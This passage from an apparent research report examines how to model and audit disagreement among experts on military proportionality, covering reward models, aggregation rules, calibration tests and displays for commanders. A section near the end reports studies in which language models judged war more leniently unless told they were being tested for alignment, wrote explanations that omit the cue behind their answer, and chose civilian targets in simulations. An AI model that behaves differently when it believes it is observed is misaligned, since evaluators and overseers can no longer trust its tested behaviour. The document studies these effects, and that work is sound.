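r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²).

Var(μ) measures how much the mean scores differ from option to option, and the average σ² how much scores vary for the same option. The share of variation due to hidden context, 1 − r², is the average σ² divided by the sum of the two. If Var(μ) is 4 and the average σ² is 1, that share is 20 percent.

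Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in judgments hidden context accounted for in the chatbot dataset, where some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harm. With the bell-curve version, the share was 11 percent for the helpfulness judgments, 23 percent for the harm judgments and 47 percent for the mixture. The model had no labels showing which question a rater had answered, so this is good evidence that the method can detect a hidden mixture. The version with a list of scores gave 37, 47 and 59 percent. A result of 47 percent could therefore come from the mixture in one version or from the harm judgments alone in the other, so an auditor should compare datasets only with the same version.

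A high share does not prove stable disagreement, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random errors as hidden context, and raters who waver can produce the same spread as raters who disagree. Comparisons also miss some disagreement. If one rater scores every attack two points lower than another, both will still make the same choice between any two attacks. The options therefore have to include "no strike". Fang and colleagues supplement comparisons with coarse labels such as good, normal and bad, and in a strike dataset "lawful" and "unlawful" could serve the same purpose.

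One way to use the spread is to score each option by a low percentile of its curve instead of its mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared the two methods on the trick prompts described earlier. When they ranked answers by the mean, the two distributional models scored the harmful answer higher 31 and 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the standard model. Ranking by the 1st percentile reduced those rates to 20 and 13 percent, with accuracy on helpfulness about two points below the standard model's. Under the same rule, the large bomb would score higher than not striking only if at least 99 percent of its curve lay above zero. The choice of percentile therefore determines how much dissent is enough to block an attack.

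### A model for each rater or group

Distributional preference learning works on anonymous answers, but *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that it is mainly meant to detect hidden context, not to serve particular users. If the dataset records who gave each answer, a developer can fit separate reward models. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers typically group raters by demographics or by similar answers, then fit one model to each group.

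A model fitted to one rater has very little data to learn from. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) therefore learns a few scoring functions that all raters share, plus a set of weights for each rater that sum to one. Training fits the functions and weights together to each rater's own choices. Suppose one function scores the large bomb at −2 compared with no strike, and another scores it at 1. A rater who weights them equally gives the bomb −0.5, and a rater with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives it 0.4. The paper treats the resulting models as potential members of a jury. For the workshop, a well-fitted jury would return 20 scores, 12 above zero and 8 below. With only a few functions, though, there may be no separate function for a concern that two raters share, such as the loss of a district's only clinic.

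Someone still has to turn the separate scores into a decision. Halpern and colleagues describe one option, drawing a model at random each time, which preserves variety and can be valuable in creative work. A targeting system that did this would recommend a strike on some days and recommend against it on others, even if the facts were identical.

Another approach protects the group that the result serves worst. Chua and colleagues list a method called MaxMin-RLHF among the training objectives that account for groups. The general idea, known as maximin, is to find the lowest score that any group gives each option, then choose the option whose lowest score is highest.

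| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No strike | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' scores | 9 | 5 | 3 | |
| Lawyers' scores | 1 | 4 | 8 | |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | 3 | small bomb |
| Lowest score if the officers' scores double | 1 | 4 | 6 | no strike |
| Lowest score with a third group that scores 0, 1 and 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | no strike |

Doubling the officers' scores changes the result, even though it doesn't change which options they prefer. A Bradley–Terry model puts wider gaps between a group's scores when its members choose more consistently, so two groups' scores have no common unit unless the developer supplies one. The third group could consist of two raters who oppose any civilian deaths. They can overrule everyone else if the developer treats them as a separate group, but they have little influence if the developer leaves them among the lawyers.

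Whoever defines the groups therefore has much control over the result. If the system instead lets its user select a group's model, the commander can choose the one that permits the attack. Letting users choose makes sense for a chatbot, where they mostly bear the consequences of their own preferences, but here the people in the houses next to the workshop bear the consequences and have no say in the choice.

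### Letting the model find the groups

In a mixture model, the developer decides how many groups to allow, and training finds the preferences that best explain the choices. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes such a model for deciding who receives humanitarian aid first when there is not enough for everyone. Participants choose between possible recipients, and in some cases they may split the budget or refuse all of them. They can also skip a case and give a reason, but Nowak excludes skipped cases from training.

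AllotNet describes each alternative with 15 features, seven of which are ethical criteria, and has eight sets of weights for these features. Nowak calls the sets "experts", though they are lists of numbers, not people. A small network, the gate, blends the eight sets for each participant based on context such as assigned role, language, country and answering speed. A training penalty discourages the gate from assigning everyone to the same set. An auditor can read all eight sets in a table of 120 numbers. A similar model of the workshop case might find one set of weights that favors the bomb and another that weighs against it, and estimate how common each is among the raters.

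Nowak trained and tested AllotNet on simulated people whose preferences Nowak had fixed in advance. The simulation contained eight hidden types of people and produced about 104 million responses. AllotNet passed all 16 checks that Nowak had specified beforehand, although Nowak acknowledges that two were weaker than their titles suggest. It ranked the seven criteria correctly, and its groups matched the hidden types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.671, against a pass mark of 0.25. On this index, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. The only real data came from 12 people testing the questionnaire, and Nowak did not use it for training.

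A planted population is a sensible first test, because real moral judgments come with no answer key. But the simulated people fitted the model closely. They came in eight types, matching the model's eight sets of weights, and made most choices by adding up weighted criteria plus random noise, much as choices are modeled in AllotNet. Real officers might form three groups or thirty, and some may treat the loss of a hospital as an absolute bar instead of one weight among several. Nowak writes that the checks show nothing about human values.

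A panel of experts would also supply far less data. Nowak cites a guideline of at least 50 observations for each weight in a neural choice model. By that guideline, the small correction network in AllotNet, which has 2,353 weights, would need about 118,000 choices. If 100 officers each judged 60 vignettes, they would supply 6,000. For the real aid study, Nowak plans to compare AllotNet with a hierarchical Bayesian model, an established method for small samples.

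The gate can also bring averaging back. If its inputs don't show which type a participant belongs to, it blends the sets of weights, which averages their scores. Suppose one camp's weights put the strike 6 points above no strike, the other's put it 1 point below, and the gate blends the two equally. The blended weights put the strike 2.5 points above, which implies that 92 percent of these participants would choose it. But the two camps would choose it 99.8 and 27 percent of the time, so the correct figure for an even mix is 63 percent. This could easily happen with experts, since a gate given only their profession would blend the hawks and doves among the 331 Israeli lawyers.

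AllotNet estimates how far participants favor recipients who resemble themselves, and its clean mode sets those weights to zero. The developer of a proportionality model could usefully do the same, by measuring whether raters accept more deaths among foreign civilians than among their own and then removing the difference. Someone would have to decide which weights count as bias. Readings of the law differ, for instance, on whether the attacking soldiers' safety is a legitimate military advantage or whether giving it weight is a bias.

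### Learning only from cases where experts agree

A cautious developer might use only the answers on which experts agree. In the child maltreatment study described earlier, De-Arteaga and colleagues used call workers' consistent decisions to supplement the foster-care records, which miss at-risk children whom other kinds of help could protect. This made the model significantly more precise on such cases.

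A collection of proportionality judgments has no such records, so the disputed cases have no label. If a label requires agreement from three quarters of the officers in the experiment by Statman and colleagues, attacks on the enemy headquarters expected to kill between 30 and 200 civilians get no label.

A model trained on the labeled cases will still give a score to an attack expected to kill 80. Suppose the training file contains acceptable attacks with 10 deaths and equally many excessive ones with 1,000. A simple curve fitted on a logarithmic scale switches from "acceptable" to "excessive" halfway between them, at 100 deaths. If the collector had written the excessive cases with 10,000 deaths, it would switch at about 316. The officers' views are the same in both files, so the limit depends only on which easy cases the collector happened to write. Because the labels never conflict, training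 also makes the curve as steep as its settings allow, so the model's scores can look confident on both sides of a limit that no expert chose.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also propose a deferral model, which uses the estimate of consistency to decide when to leave a case to a person. Ideally, it would return no verdict in the workshop case. Deferring is less misleading than scoring a case in the unlabeled middle, but it limits the model to the cases where commanders need the least help. It might still catch a gross error by a tired staff.

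### Combining ranges of acceptable conduct

The reasonable commander standard allows a range of decisions, so a developer could ask each rater for a range and combine the answers. *The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) studies the problem of combining ranges for legal standards such as the reasonable person standard. Each member of a community considers some range of conduct acceptable, such as a range of driving speeds, and the law needs one range for everybody.

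A majority vote on each point can produce a nonsensical range with a gap in it. In one of Miller's examples, three people accept the ranges 1 to 6, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5. A majority accepts everything between 2 and 3 and between 4 and 5, but rejects what lies between 3 and 4. Miller instead proposes endpoint rules, which combine the lower ends and the upper ends separately. The combined range runs from the p-th lowest lower end to the q-th highest upper end, where p + q is at most one more than the number of people. In the example, this gives 1 to 6 if p and q are both 1, and 2 to 5, the median of each end, if both are 2.

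Miller's main theorem is that the endpoint rules are the only ones that meet four conditions:

- exchanging two people's answers leaves the result unchanged;
- if each person's new range contains the old one, the new result contains the old result;
- small changes in the answers produce only small changes in the result;
- stretching or compressing parts of the scale, without changing the order of its points, changes the result in the same way.

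The last condition excludes any rule that places the lower end of its result at a point where nobody's range begins or ends. The scale could be stretched around that point without moving the ends of anyone's range. The result would then have to move with the scale, but it would also have to stay where it was because the answers had not changed. An average of the ends fails for this reason.

A second theorem replaces the last three conditions with two others: nobody can gain by misreporting, and adding the same amount to every answer adds that amount to the result. Again, only the endpoint rules qualify. The first condition matters because a rater who wants a higher limit can raise an average by exaggerating. The theorem assumes that each person has one favorite range and does not prefer a result whose ends lie further from it.

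Miller's model suits the reasonable commander standard in one important respect, because it assumes no correct answer behind the different judgments. It suits harm thresholds less well. A rater who would accept up to 50 deaths accepts the range from 0 to 50, and every other rater's range also starts at zero. The endpoint rule then picks the q-th highest threshold, but the theorem does not fix q, so the result could be the threshold of the most permissive rater, the median rater or the strictest one. Miller also warns that the theorem's conditions are less convincing on a scale with a natural zero, and that other rules may satisfy them when some ranges never occur. Taking logarithms removes the zero, but the ranges then have no lower limit, and the theorem covers only ranges with two finite ends.

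Endpoint rules work better with the two numbers suggested earlier, the largest toll a rater would confidently accept and the smallest the rater would confidently call excessive. Suppose five raters give ranges of doubt of 10 to 60, 20 to 150, 30 to 400, 45 to 55, and 100 to 300 deaths. The median rule combines these into a range of 30 to 150. Below 30 deaths, at least three of the five confidently accept the attack, and above 150 at least three confidently call it excessive. Between those figures neither side has a confident majority, so the collector can define a case in that range as divided.

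Miller's first condition gives every rater equal influence, but Miller doubts that a "reasonable doctor" standard should give an experienced doctor's judgment the same weight as a resident's. The same doubt applies to a panel that includes both a general and a new lieutenant. The model also covers only one scale at a time, and Miller leaves trade-offs between two scales to future research.

The proportionality rule is a trade-off between two scales, so a collector would have to combine the answers separately for each target. Suppose three raters give thresholds of 10, 50 and 100 deaths for a headquarters and, in the same order, 10, 50 and 20 for an air base. The medians are 50 and 20, which value the headquarters at 2.5 times the base. None of the raters holds that ratio, since the first two value the targets equally and the third values the headquarters at five times the base.

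### Steering by named values in battlefield triage

The nearest military precedent for modeling experts who disagree is In the Moment, a programme on medical triage (deciding which casualties to treat first) run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2022) planned to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match a particular person's, in a way that predicts whether users will trust the algorithm. DARPA (2023) named the software company Kitware as one of the algorithms' developers and planned to move from small units to mass casualties. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity.

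*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of 62 triage scenarios for this approach. Each scenario tests one of six attributes of a decision-maker: following protocol (3 scenarios), fairness (6), risk aversion (8), continuing to treat current patients (12), moral desert (a preference for patients who have behaved well; 12), and utilitarianism (21). Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labeled each choice as high or low in the attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

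The researchers gave existing language models a written description of the target, such as high fairness, instead of training a reward model, and counted how often each model chose the matching option. To make the choices more reliable, they asked five times with the high description and five times with the low one, and counted a choice made under the opposite description as a vote against that option. With no target, Llama 2 13B chose the high option 49 percent of the time and the low option 51 percent. With the description alone, it chose the matching option 80 percent of the time for high targets and 76 percent for low ones, and repeated sampling raised these figures to 83 and 86 percent. The full method did not work on Falcon 7B, which scored 47 and 49 percent.

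In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found frequent labeling errors in the original dataset, revised it and expanded it to 200 cases. Their method has the language model list the options and relevant facts, give each fact a weight, and calculate a score. With GPT-4o, since superseded, the method matched high targets 90.5 percent of the time and low targets 68 percent. GPT-4 with ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 84 and 16 percent. Those two scores add up to 100, as one would expect if the model gave the same answers regardless of the target.

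When experts disagree about a strike vignette, a steered model would give one answer for a commander who puts great weight on his soldiers' safety and another for a commander who does not. This makes the source of the disagreement visible and requires little training data. But the triage dataset doesn't show that experts' disagreements follow such attributes. It was designed to make the link between each choice and its label obvious, so the scores measure whether a model follows an instruction, not whether it reproduces the judgments of a panel of medics.

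Triage is an imperfect guide to attacks for other reasons too. A medic decides who receives help, and every choice benefits somebody, whereas a commander decides whether to cause harm, can usually refrain, and may have no lawful way to attack. Some attributes also don't carry over to targeting. In one *ALIGN* (2025) example, a model steered towards high moral desert treated a thief after the less badly injured person who had tried to stop the thief. The equivalent in targeting would be to give civilians less weight because they support the enemy, which conflicts with the equal weight the Quebec experts gave to civilian lives.

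Steering also leaves open who sets the target. Kitware reports that its aligned systems earned higher trust ratings in the first phase, and McVay's *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* also lists alignment as a predictor of trust. Both accounts come from contractors on the programme. Even if they are right, a lenient commander may trust a model because it is equally lenient.

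### When the spread crosses the legal line

When part of the panel considers an attack lawful and part considers it excessive, the developer or the armed force still has to choose a rule for what to do, because none of these methods provides one. The table applies three rules to the officers' thresholds for the enemy headquarters, which had a median of 50 deaths and quartiles of 30 and 200.

| Rule | 20 deaths | 45 deaths | 300 deaths |
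|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the median | permit | permit | forbid |
| Follow the stricter quarter of the panel | permit | forbid | forbid |
| Refer cases between the quartiles to a person | permit | refer | forbid |

One extreme or dishonest answer barely moves the median. But an attack can count as permissible under the median even when nearly half the panel objects to it, and if raters' strictness is stable, the same raters are outvoted every time. The median also depends on the mix of raters, as the gap between American and Israeli officers showed.

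An armed force that wants to protect civilians when experts disagree could follow the strictest defensible view. It would first have to decide which views are defensible. A rater who permits no civilian deaths is not applying the proportionality rule, but raters who permit only a few are harder to classify. The strictest answer also depends on the size of the panel. In the earlier example, where the middle answer was 50 deaths and a typical answer was five times higher or lower, the strictest of ten raters would typically accept about 4 deaths and the strictest of a hundred less than one. A fixed percentile avoids this problem, since the 10th percentile would be about 6 deaths for any large panel. When a strict rule blocks an attack, it leaves in danger the people the attack would have protected, such as the soldiers crossing the river within range of the rockets.

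Referring divided cases to a person avoids building either answer into the software. Nowak adopts a version of this for aid, where the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. In targeting, the person who receives the case may be no better placed to resolve it than the panel was. If 12 in 20 officers would approve the large bomb, whether it is approved depends on who is on duty. Sending every such case to the same senior officer would make the decisions more consistent, but it would do so by applying that officer's tradeoff to every case.

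Referral also requires a model that recognizes divided cases, and the chatbot reward models described earlier were no better than chance at this. If the model wrongly treats a case as settled, no one reviews it. Review also takes time, and in the workshop case the commander has one hour. If nobody answers by then, the system needs a default, so someone must again choose between the median and a stricter view. The compromise that Statman and colleagues suggested for doubtful cases would make the default depend on whether the war threatens the state's existence. A force that relies on referral should set its default before the first case arrives and record who chose it, because under time pressure the default may decide many of the hardest cases.

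## Testing a trained model against experts who disagree

Referring cases to a person when experts disagree works only if the model can identify those cases. Models are usually tested for accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the recorded one. Using this test means treating one answer to each case as right. Maathuis's program reached 100 percent accuracy because a rule set one answer for each of its 54 cases, but officers on a panel may disagree about the answer to a case.

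Some tests avoid expert disagreement by testing knowledge of the rule instead of its application. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of military questions for language models, includes a question about an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. Two officers would both choose that answer even if one would accept 2 deaths and the other 200, and so would a model that had only memorised the rule.

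### The best score any model can get

Suppose a large panel has judged a set of attacks, splitting 50:50 on a third of them, 70:30 on another third and 95:5 on the rest. For each attack, an auditor picks one rater at random and checks whether the model predicted that rater's answer. If the model's input doesn't identify the rater, the model can do no better than predict the majority answer every time. It will be right on 50, 70 and 95 percent of the attacks in the three groups, for an average accuracy of about 72 percent. No model can be expected to score higher on this test, so a developer who reports 90 percent has probably tested against something else, such as majority labels.

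A model can reach a higher accuracy if it is told who is answering and those who disagree do so consistently. In the kidney study described earlier, participants' answers on controversial pairs matched their own usual choice far more often than the majority's, so a model of each participant could in principle have beaten any model of the whole group.

Small panels make the ceiling look too high. If opinion is evenly divided and the collector asks only three people, at least two of them must agree. The larger side will contain 75 percent of the raters on average, although the true ceiling is 50 percent. With ten raters, the estimate still averages 62 percent. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) notes that earlier research on disagreement neither measured such ceilings nor addressed the bias from having few raters. An auditor can get a second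 estimate by checking how often one rater agrees with the majority of the others, but this tends to be too low because the majority in a small group sometimes differs from the majority of all experts. For a 70:30 case with three raters, the two estimates average 79 and 58 percent, while the true ceiling is 70 percent.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Even a model that reaches the accuracy ceiling may be useless for finding divided cases. For example, one model might report the panel's shares correctly, as 50, 70 or 95 percent, while another is always 95 percent sure of the majority view and picks a side at random when the panel is evenly split. Both would have an accuracy of 72 percent.

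The Brier score distinguishes them. It is the average squared difference between the probability a model gave an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the rater gave that answer and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. On a case where raters split 70:30, the overconfident model, which gives the majority answer a probability of 0.95, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27.

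| Split among raters | Model that reports the shares | Model that is always 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70:30 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 95:5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.26 |

If q is the share of raters who give an answer and p is the probability the model assigned to it, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from disagreement among the raters, and no model can reduce it without knowing which rater is answering. The second is the model's error, which is zero only when p equals q. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) therefore classifies the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. In the example, the overconfident model's error averages 0.09 and the other model's is zero.

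An auditor who uses majority labels loses this advantage. If the auditor drops the tied cases and counts the majority answer as correct in the others, the overconfident model now scores 0.0025 and the accurate one 0.046, so the worse model gets the better score. Expected calibration error, a popular measure that compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, has a similar fault. On the 70:30 cases, the answer of a model that correctly reports 70 percent always matches the majority label, so the model looks too cautious. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* cites a 2022 demonstration by Baan and colleagues that this measure is not valid when people inherently disagree.

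### What an auditor should ask for

A good Brier score on one test set can still hide serious faults. An auditor should ask for at least these checks:

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Test on raters left out of training | The model has learned the habits of particular people |
| Test on a nation left out of training | The model presents one army's tradeoff as everyone's |
| Report results for each role | A good average hides poor predictions for a small group |
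| Change only the military value of the target | The model counts deaths and ignores what the attack would gain |
| Change only the order or wording | The model responds to how someone wrote the case |
| Report disputed cases apart from clear ones | Easy cases hide overconfidence about hard ones |

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), the researchers retrained their models on the answers of 80 of 100 raters, tested them against the 20 they had left out, and reached the same conclusions as before. But raters from the same pool often share a background, so this test does not show how well a model would predict judgments in another army. For example, a model trained only on the American officers questioned by Statman and colleagues would predict that most officers accept 100 expected civilian deaths in an attack on the enemy headquarters,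 and it would be wrong about the Israeli officers.

Results for each role matter most when one group is small. In the earlier panel of 80 officers and 20 lawyers, 60 percent of the officers and 30 percent of the lawyers accept an attack. A model that predicts 60 percent for everybody has a squared error of zero for the officers and 0.09 for the lawyers. The average across the panel is only 0.018, although the model predicts twice the actual level of support among lawyers.

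To check whether a model takes military value into account, an auditor could take the full workshop vignette and shorten the expected delay to the division from two days to two hours, keeping the eight civilian deaths the same. Predicted acceptance should fall, but it might not if the model had learned from strikes approved under a fixed casualty cut-off. The size of the fall matters too, so experts should judge both versions. If the model's predicted acceptance falls only a tenth as much as the experts' acceptance, its predictions still depend mostly on the number of deaths.

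The auditor should use the raters' answers to sort cases into disputed and clear ones, because an overconfident model's answers would make every case look clear. As with Krippendorff's alpha, the mix of cases also strongly affects the average. If 90 percent of the test cases split 95:5 and the rest were divided equally between 70:30 and 50:50, the same overconfident model's average error would drop from 0.09 to 0.01.

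A model that passes all these checks has passed them only on the auditor's cases. Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). They divide the case for trusting a system into a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument that test evidence applies in the field. They consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents, which pursue goals, use tools and may retain memory. A reward model that only scores options is simpler, but a developer could use it to train such an agent.

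Richard and colleagues recommend narrowing claims and setting conditions under which evidence expires. A developer might claim only that a model predicts how one army's officers divide over air strikes on fixed targets, and agree to repeat the tests when the army changes its doctrine. Using the model in a different war should also require new tests. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that data from one conflict may be inappropriate for testing a system meant for another.

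### Whether language models can replace the experts

This testing takes many expert answers, and officers' time is scarce. Developers may want to use language models as raters instead, since they could judge thousands of vignettes in an afternoon. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested models in this role on five datasets from three specialist domains. The models fell short of human experts, and letting them reason at length or take several attempts gave marginal gains at best. Newer models may do better, but reproducing how a whole panel divides is harder than matching an expert's label.

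An older comparison is closer to military judgment. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) summarises the result as a difference between the models and the experts in strategic tendencies and in how much aggression they considered appropriate.

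Recent models can also change their judgments when they read that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models from 13 developers to act as a country's leader and rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. Five features could each be low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

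The sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, by 5.4 to 26.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This seems to have happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success, rather than more weight to civilian victims. Chupilkin rescaled the scores so that each model's answers had the same spread with and without the sentence. On that scale, the effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations, while the effect of high civilian casualties went from 0.81 to 0.88, a change that could be due to chance.

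Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. He tested only one, unusually direct sentence, and subtler hints might have weaker effects. Still, anyone who uses language models as raters and mentions "human values" in the instructions could get stricter answers and a different tradeoff. Chupilkin recommends that auditors vary such a sentence and measure the effect. The same precaution makes sense for a trained proportionality model, especially if it reads free text.

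*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* let models choose targets in 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all since superseded. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and ports, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals.

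| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | about two thirds | about one third | about one sixth |
| Average strikes on mixed-use targets per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only pair of models with a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes. The study assigned each civilian or mixed-use target a death toll averaged from three real attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average toll per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression.

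Neither experiment measures proportionality judgment directly. Chupilkin's models decided whether to start a war, which is governed by a separate body of law, and two of his five features, domestic support and economic cost, are not part of the proportionality rule. He described casualties only as "low" or "high", so the answers don't give a harm threshold. The targeting simulations always counted a railway station as 30 deaths, regardless of the military advantage of destroying it.

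A direct test would give language models the vignettes that an expert panel has already judged, then compare the two sets of answers. The comparison has to include how much the answers vary within each set. Asking one model the same question 20 times measures how consistent its answers are, while asking 20 models once each measures how much the models differ. Either kind of variation might resemble the experts' disagreement by coincidence. If a model matched the panel's split on new cases and also passed the checks above, a collector could reasonably use it to test draft vignettes. Using it to replace the panel would require fresh expert answers every time the cases, the army or the model changed, which would remove much of the saving.

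### What reaches the commander

Even if a model has passed its tests and predicts the panel's division correctly, the commander may never see that division. In the workshop case, 12 of 20 raters preferred the large bomb to no strike, and a standard reward model would put the bomb 0.41 points ahead. Software could display that number, or list the bomb first, without showing how the raters split.

A fuller display might read: "12 of 20 raters would permit this attack. Of the 8 who would not, 5 thought eight deaths too many to prevent a two-day delay, and 3 did not count your soldiers' safety as a military advantage." The reasons in this example are invented, but a commander could check reasons like these against the current situation. If headquarters has just postponed the river crossing, much of the advantage that persuaded the 12 has gone. The commander can tell from the fuller display, but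 not from a score of 0.41, that the prediction no longer fits.

A commander could also misread the fuller display, taking "60 percent" as the chance that the attack is lawful when it is only the share of a particular panel that would permit it. The display should also separate disagreement among the raters from the model's uncertainty, because a 60 percent prediction based on many similar cases is better founded than one for a kind of target the panel never saw. The reasons shown should come from the raters' own records wherever possible, since research cited by Chupilkin shows that language models can write explanations that omit the cue that changed their answer.

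It is uncertain how much officers would rely on such a display. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target identification task. The cadets made a first judgment, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less likely than 702 members of the public from nine countries to trust automated advice too much (automation bias) or to reject good advice because it came from a machine. This is encouraging, although the cadets had not yet commanded anyone, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Officers can also learn from experience when to distrust advice on identifying a target, because that task has a correct answer, but they could not learn this about advice on excessive harm.

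Human Rights Watch argues that AI advice degrades the judgment the law requires, because users defer to machine outputs that may be unreliable in ways the interface does not show. Statistical inference then replaces the qualitative assessment of whether harm is excessive. The organisation wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. Its objection also applies to systems that report the spread of expert opinion instead of a single score. Staff who read every day that 12 of 20 experts approve may begin to treat any majority as permission and stop asking what the other eight objected to.

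In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) expects numbers to make the law more determinate. AI systems need precise parameters, so armed forces that use them will have to specify what they mean by vague terms such as "excessive". Allies who operate together may come to share these specifications, and armies may apply them even without AI. Vestner thinks this would leave less room for emotion and instinct but would not necessarily make targeting less humane. The attraction is that civilians' safety would depend less on which commander was on duty.

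Vestner reasons from existing technology and does not test the prediction. He also concedes that states may avoid common figures to keep their freedom of action. More importantly, consistent decisions are only as good as the standard they follow. If every commander followed the same model, their decisions would agree because of the software, and a developer who retrained the model on a different panel could change them all at once.

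Both sides make predictions about how officers behave that an experiment could test. Researchers could give officers the same vignettes and randomly assign them to see no model output, a single score, or the spread and the raters' reasons. A few outputs would contain a planted error, such as a prediction based on eight deaths when the file says eighteen. If the officers agreed more and still caught the errors, Vestner's case would be stronger. If they agreed more but missed the errors, the output would be replacing their judgment, as Human Rights Watch fears. Asking half of each group to write down an answer before seeing the output would show whether that precaution helps.

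The officers should also work at a realistic pace. Human Rights Watch describes a British prototype, Project ASGARD, whose promoters say it can cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. A commander with an hour to decide on the workshop can read why eight raters objected, but one with two minutes may look only at the number, even if the reasons are also on the screen.
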